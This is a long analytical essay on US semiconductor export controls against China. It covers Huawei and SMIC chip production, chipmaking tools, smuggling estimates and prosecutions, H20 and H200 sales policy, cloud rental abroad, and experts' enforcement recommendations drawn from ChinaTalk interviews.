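McGuire noticed that Huawei planned at least one 2026 chip that would be weaker than the 910C. The Ascend 950 did turn out weaker, with about half the computing power of Nvidia's 2022 H100, which the 910C nearly matched on paper. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies to improve yield. Defects are scattered across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. This mattered less for the 910C because many of its dies came from TSMC.

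He was probably wrong about how many chips Huawei was making. He trusted the Commerce Department's statement that Huawei could make only 200,000 in 2025, and thought a press report implying 300,000 supported it. Patel and colleagues put the year's output at 805,000, and Epoch AI later estimated about 800,000. The higher figures look more likely, because Huawei had obtained over 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of the controls and did not have to wait for SMIC to make them.

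SMIC has made some progress, but its best process in mass production, N+3, fits only half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects N+3's successor to increase that density by just 20%. Huawei nevertheless plans to double performance with each of its next two generations, mostly by using bigger dies or putting more of them in each package. The first chip expected to come close to Nvidia's B200, which dates from late 2024, is due in late 2028.

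Huawei also connects more chips than Nvidia does. Its next system links 8,192, but the connections between distant chips are slower and may become congested. McGuire assumes no losses, so he probably overestimates the system's performance.

Huawei hopes to start stacking one processor die on top of another in its Ascend AI chips from 2030, which would fit in more circuits without a more advanced manufacturing process. It is starting with phone chips because their dies are small. If 70% of phone dies work, the same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre AI dies working. Both dies would work in about half of two-layer phone stacks, but in only about 1% of AI stacks. Most of the machines for bonding the layers are not under US export controls, so low yield is the bigger obstacle.

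### The chipmaking tools China can still buy

China got most of its lithography machines legally. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute estimate in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) that Chinese firms bought about 90 advanced DUV machines from ASML in 2024 alone. They think these machines could process several million wafers of 7-nanometre-class chips.

By their figures, each machine can expose at most 2.4 million wafers a year, so 90 machines could make 216 million exposures a year. A 7-nanometre chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and about a dozen of them take two to four exposures each, so each wafer needs around 100 exposures. The 90 machines could therefore process about two million wafers a year if they did every step and never stopped, or more if older machines handled the easier layers. Even two million is twice SMIC's expected advanced capacity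 for 2027, so a shortage of DUV machines is probably not what limits SMIC's output.

The cost of using them this way is a bigger handicap. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's and has yields as low as 20%.

The rules on tools depend heavily on who the buyer is and what it says it will make. A factory can order a machine for older chips and then use it for 7-nanometre ones. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that ASML could still sell some SMIC sites the NXT:1980, a machine that can make 7-nanometre chips. Japanese and Dutch restrictions often came six months after American ones or not at all, which gave Chinese buyers time to place large orders.

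That autumn, Washington tried to close one of the gaps with a new Affiliates Rule, under which any company at least half-owned by a firm on the Entity List would face the same restrictions as its owner. McGuire praised the rule on ChinaTalk the week it came out and named CXMT's subsidiaries among those it would cover, although CXMT itself was not on the list. According to Feith, the administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened to retaliate. He adds that the Commerce Department has reportedly used private letters to restrict sales to one Chinese factory, but that Entity List additions in 2026 were on course for their lowest level in a decade. The MATCH Act, a bill that would ban the sale and servicing of key tools across China, was before the Senate when he testified in June.

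### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Critics argue that the controls push China to build the industry Washington wants to hold back, and there is evidence for this. Huawei bought almost no chipmaking tools in 2022. By 2024 it was spending $7.3 billion a year on them, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, and it was building its own factories. Chinese AI companies that can't get enough Nvidia chips have a reason to help Huawei fix its software. Wang and colleagues believe Chinese chip designers would still choose foreign HBM if they could get it, so the ban has created customers for CXMT.

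Feith, who worked on technology policy in the Trump White House, replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, and that its drive for self-reliance began long before the chip rules. That shows Beijing would have pursued its own chips without the controls, but not that it would have moved as fast.

The objection is weaker for memory and tools than for finished chips. Huawei uses foreign HBM in the processors that compete with Nvidia's. Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough foreign HBM, Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026. Lifting the HBM ban might hurt CXMT, but it would help Huawei enormously. Even for finished chips, McGuire doubts that American sales would hold Huawei back much, because Beijing can reserve enough of the market for Huawei to sell every chip it makes and let Nvidia supply the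 rest.

Epoch AI's forecasts support both the critics and the defenders of the controls. It expects the computing power Huawei can produce with Chinese HBM to rise about eightfold between 2026 and 2028, from the equivalent of roughly 120,000 H100s to just under a million. But Huawei's total for 2026, including chips with foreign or slower memory, is already 880,000. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone in 2028, it would therefore produce only slightly more computing power than in 2026. Over the same period, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to go from 23 million H100-equivalents a year to nearly 100 million.

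## How do Nvidia chips still reach China, and what should the US change?

Chinese companies can buy smuggled Nvidia chips or ones that Washington allows Nvidia to sell them, or they can rent computing power in other countries. Renting probably supplies more computing power than smuggling, though smuggling gets the most attention.

### The people Steve Burke met

Burke had just released a three-hour documentary that followed banned graphics cards from American sellers to Chinese users when he spoke to Schneider in August 2025. He wanted one person for each step in the chain. His first contact was Vinci Chow of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, whose name had appeared in an old Reuters story. Chow would not name his suppliers, but he told Burke where to look. Burke then searched for banned chips on Alibaba's shopping site, found them everywhere, and offered to buy a card from any seller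 who would talk on camera.

Most of the people Burke found were ordinary traders. Vincent, who ran a one-man trading company, didn't know which cards the US had banned, and was baffled that the RTX 5090 could be one of them when he could buy it at the market. A repair shop added memory to cards to make them more useful for AI. It also replaced broken parts that cost a few cents, which kept banned processors in use. Only one man struck Burke as clearly breaking the law. He bought cards from Americans through Craigslist and Facebook Marketplace and took them to China to resell.

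China does not ban these chips, so Vincent and the repair shop were doing nothing illegal there. Schneider thought this was why they were willing to talk to a Western journalist. The lack of a ban also makes American enforcement harder, because the local police have no reason to look for a chip once it reaches China.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called smuggling a non-starter and joked that nobody could fit a Grace Blackwell system, which fills a server rack, in a pocket. Burke told ChinaTalk that it fits in a crate. At a testing firm in Taiwan, he saw several of these systems and was told they were going to China. The firm did not let him film them, so viewers have only his account of the most important thing he saw.

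Several of his interviewees thought Nvidia was deliberately ignoring the smuggling, though small traders would have little way of knowing. Nvidia says that its own checks have led to prosecutions and that it won't service or support smuggled systems (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). The repair shop shows that buyers of single cards can manage without that support, but it is less clear whether the owner of a whole rack could.

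Burke also thinks the US measures chips badly. He suspects that officials chose the chips they wanted to ban and worked backwards to a formula, which then failed when the next generation came out. He would judge a chip first by how long it takes to finish a real job, then by its memory, and last by its calculating speed. The US had already used memory bandwidth to restrict one chip, the H20, when he said this. He conceded that crude limits can work. A professor had told him about being willing to wait another day or two for a slower chip to finish, and Burke pointed out that this delay is roughly what the US government wants.

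### How many chips do smugglers bring in?

A few filmed cases can show how the trade works but not how big it is, especially since large smugglers have more reason to avoid cameras. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses indictments and press reports to list about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, that allegedly went missing or left legal supply chains in 2024 and 2025. The cases range from a college student who moved six chips to two companies that account for almost 90% of the computing power.

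Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how much smuggling these cases miss. The first starts with the number of chips that allegedly left legal supply chains, reduces that number to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then divides by the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch AI's central guess for that share is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate depends heavily on this guess, because a detection rate of 10% implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80%.

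The second method starts with the sellers in China. Reporters had found 70 to 100 of them in 2024. Epoch AI multiplied a range of seller numbers by 204 to 12,000 chips per seller per year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

| Estimate of smuggling through 2025 | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from missing chips | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
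| Epoch AI, from sellers in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Zakaria, for ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |

The combined median would be about a third of China's total computing power. The estimates agree fairly well but are not independent. Zakaria started from a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and Epoch AI's second method relies heavily on the same work. Epoch AI also notes that averaging its two results narrows the range. I therefore trust the lower end, which is close to the total of the known cases, more than the median.

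The known cases are mostly allegations. In March 2026, federal prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro. They accuse him of masterminding a scheme to send $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. According to Gerut, Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not named Supermicro in the case.

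Epoch AI counts about 141,000 H100-equivalents in these servers, half of the known total. The indictment says that most of the servers went to China, but it explicitly places only $510 million worth there. The other big case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the missing processors, roughly 50,000, are in China.

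Suppliers do stop some orders. In another case from March 2026, prosecutors allege that three men tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million by pretending the customers were in Thailand. One company's compliance checks blocked the purchase. When one of the men drafted a sales pitch that mentioned Chinese buyers, his partner allegedly replied, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA."

### The H20 and the H200

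Until April 2025, Chinese companies could legally buy the H20, which calculates far more slowly than the H100 but has better memory. Heim explained in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, an August 2025 interview with him and Miller, that the H20 has six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, compared with the H100's five, and can read four terabytes of data from them per second.

Fast memory suits inference because a model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model from memory for each token. Suppose that a model takes up 40 gigabytes. An H20 can read it 100 times a second, so it can write at most 100 tokens a second for a single user. An H100, which reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, can manage only 84. Its extra calculating power is no help while it waits for data. In training, the chip processes many tokens each time it reads the model, so calculating power matters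 much more and the H20 does badly. (Serving many users at once also makes calculating power more important, so the H20's advantage in practice is smaller than this example suggests.)

Wang estimated from checks with packaging and testing firms that Nvidia was on course to ship 1.4 million H20s in 2025, and that China could have received 600,000 of them by June. He put the total since deliveries began in 2024 at over a million. This was probably too low, because Epoch AI's later figure for Chinese imports before the ban implies a total of nearly 1.5 million, in line with ChinaTalk's 2026 count. Wang suspected that some buyers were stockpiling because they expected a ban.

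The ban came in April 2025, when the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or its speed of exchanging data with other chips. Officials did this by letter, which is faster than writing a new regulation. The new limit on memory bandwidth was reportedly 1.4 terabytes a second, about a third of what the H20 offers.

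Smugglers filled part of the gap. The Financial Times reported that they brought in over $1 billion of AI chips between April and July, which Epoch AI converts to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. Three months of H20 sales at Wang's projected rate would have been 350,000 chips, or about 52,000 H100-equivalents. The smuggled chips nearly replaced the computing power of those H20s, but not their memory, because there were far fewer smuggled chips.

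In July, the Trump administration said it would let Nvidia sell the H20 again. It granted licences in August, in return for 15% of the revenue. Trump said he had asked for 20% and Huang had talked him down. Trump also called the H20 obsolete. Heim disputed this because no Chinese chip had memory as good.

But Beijing did not want the chips. Its state security ministry warned the public about spying through foreign hardware, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia, and state television reported on possible backdoors. Schneider thought this was partly a bargaining tactic and that Alibaba would buy H20s anyway. Miller was more cautious, suggesting that officials might genuinely fear backdoors, or might be protecting Huawei or pressuring Nvidia. Schneider turned out to be wrong about demand. China restricted H20 imports, and according to Epoch AI, sales did not resume.

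Trump went further in December 2025 by announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in exchange for a 25% share of the revenue. The H200 has the same computing power as the H100 and better memory than the H20, so it is good at both training and inference. In August, Trump had suggested that he might allow a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip with 30% to 50% less performance. Heim objected that chips improve too quickly for a cut of this size to matter much, and that a chip for China should be about seven times worse. By his own figures, the first Blackwell chips have only about twice the H100's computing power, so the H200 is too powerful to meet his standard.

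It is unclear how many H200s China has received. In March 2026, Huang said Nvidia was starting up production for Chinese customers. At the end of April, Epoch AI wrote that the controls were looser on paper but that the effect on legal shipments was uncertain.

### Should the US sell AI chips to China?

Supporters of selling Nvidia chips to China want to keep the country dependent on American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has talked of getting China "addicted" to it. If Chinese developers keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, Huawei gets fewer customers and less help with its own software. Jay Goldberg of the semiconductor blog Digits to Dollars told ChinaTalk in April 2025 that a gap in the market always attracts Chinese competitors, who are then impossible to dislodge.

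Selling also brings in revenue. Schneider put Huang's forecast for China at about $15 billion a year, and the US government's 15% share of that would be $2.25 billion. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues that China is less likely to invade Taiwan if it relies on chips made there. Heim accepts this only "on the margin", and Schneider thinks a Chinese leader deciding on war would have about eleven more important things to consider.

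In the same interview, Heim made the case against selling H20s to China. He argued that China was short of AI chips, so a million H20s would add a great deal to what Huawei could make. He compared them with Lutnick's figure of 200,000 Huawei chips a year, which made the H20s five times Huawei's output. Later estimates put Huawei's 2025 output at around 800,000, which would make them only 1.25 times as many. This weakens Heim's argument about numbers, but his argument about memory still holds because Huawei was relying on a limited stock of foreign HBM.

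Heim also doubted that selling chips to China would make it depend much on Nvidia. Beijing considers its own chip industry a matter of survival, and SMIC would keep improving its manufacturing for phone chips even if nobody bought Huawei's AI chips. Switching away from Nvidia's software is hard, but a company only has to do it once. Heim compared Nvidia to Volkswagen, which made a lot of money in China but did not stop the Chinese carmaker BYD from rising.

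The disagreement depends partly on when AI will become decisive. Heim conceded that if AI won't be decisive in the next four or five years, the US could sell H20s now at little risk, because the chips will soon be out of date. He opposed the sales because he thought AI might well be decisive sooner. He would have accepted them in exchange for real security concessions from China, but not for money.

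Beijing's rejection of the H20 weakens Lutnick's argument, since a government that turns away chips to protect its own industry is unlikely to let itself become addicted to them. The rejection also means the August licences probably did less harm than Heim feared. The H200 is a harder case because it is much better for training, and Chinese companies would struggle more to do without it.

### Renting chips abroad

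Heim proposes renting China computing power instead of selling it chips. American companies would still make money, and they could cut off a customer with military links or shut off access in a crisis. Chinese companies already rent computing power abroad on a large scale. ChinaTalk's 2026 count implies that they rent over 900,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling.

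The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes investments of more than $21 billion by big cloud companies in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Much of the data centre capacity will serve Chinese customers, who have reserved it for five to seven years. US law allows this, and would even if the data centres were in the United States. At least eleven Chinese organisations with links to the state have tried to get restricted technology this way.

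Renting chips to Chinese customers gives Washington more control than selling them only if someone checks who the customers are and is prepared to cut them off. Otherwise a Chinese lab benefits nearly as much as if it owned the chips. The AI diffusion rule would have set some limits on cloud access, but the Trump administration dropped it before it took effect, as the Carnegie Endowment notes.

### What Ottinger's co-signed interviews recommend

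Ottinger has a byline on the three interviews discussed below, but she does not speak in them, and none of the advice is hers.

In the interview of 6 January 2025, Heim said he wanted American cloud companies to verify their customers, as banks do. He distinguished between knowing where a chip is, who is using it, and what they are using it for, and thought cloud companies could help most with identifying the user. He also wanted more engineers in government. When he asked job candidates how they would get round the controls if they were China, surprisingly few mentioned cloud computing. He said outsiders could find a lot by searching online maps for chip factories and Chinese shopping sites for H100s. Burke confirmed the point about shopping sites seven months later by searching Alibaba.

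ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* of 15 January is mostly about chips that are diverted after a legal export. Goodrich, an adviser to RAND, described reports that the operators of one data centre packed everything up and shipped it out after Nvidia had inspected the site once. He supported continuous oversight of where chips go, but doubted whether the Commerce Department could manage it. Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, worried about Malaysia, where ByteDance and other Chinese companies were behind much of the recent growth in data centres. The country had added about three gigawatts of capacity in a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

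Heim wanted to extend the controls to the H20, which Washington did three months later and then reversed. Both he and Goodrich considered whether strict limits would drive other countries to buy Chinese chips. Goodrich knew of no large data centre outside China that used them. Heim had hardware information for 260 AI systems and had found only two trained on Huawei's Ascend 910, but he warned that officials should keep checking. Goodrich's priority was the controls on chipmaking tools, because he argued that none of the other rules would work if China could make enough good chips itself.

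Controls on tools need allies' support, which was the main concern in *Trump's Semis Trade Policy*, recorded on 18 April. Bill Reinsch of CSIS, a former trade official, compared acting alone to squeezing a balloon, because Chinese goods that the US keeps out go to Europe instead. He wanted countries to act together against Chinese overcapacity. Goldberg agreed but thought Trump had lost the chance by putting tariffs on everyone, because Europeans no longer trusted the US to lead. Schneider pointed out that a government facing 20% tariffs on its whole economy has bigger worries than one toolmaker's sales to China.

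Goldberg also thought the tariffs were hurting American chip companies. Importers paid a tariff on Nvidia processors shipped directly to the US, but not on those inside systems from Mexico, which made it more expensive to assemble AI servers in the US. China's counter-tariffs raised the price of simpler American chips just as Chinese factories were ready to supply their own. He said that if Washington wanted an American company to make advanced chips domestically, it should give Intel $50 billion.

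Schneider complained that the H20 ban had come too late and had done nothing about Huawei's access to TSMC or the gaps in the rules on tools. He thought this helped Huawei by removing a competitor and letting it keep improving its own chips. Some gaps remained a year later, when Schneider (2026) interviewed McGuire in *Emergency Pod* about the government's hurried attempt to close a loophole for overseas subsidiaries.

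Goldberg's most practical suggestion was to give the Commerce Department a thousand more inspectors and send some of them to Malaysia. Reinsch, who had lobbied Congress for more enforcement money, thought even a 25% increase in staff was unlikely. He was too pessimistic, because by May 2026 Congress had approved an extra $44 million and the administration was asking for 1,077 positions, about twice the existing number. The request would still provide only about half the increase Goldberg wanted.

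Reinsch also advised against expecting perfect enforcement. If Iran needs 100,000 centrifuges for a nuclear weapon, he said, a government that tries to keep out every one will fail, but it might be able to limit Iran to 25,000 that cost five times as much and stretch a three-year programme to ten years. The markup on smuggled Nvidia servers is much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that they resell in China for roughly 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.
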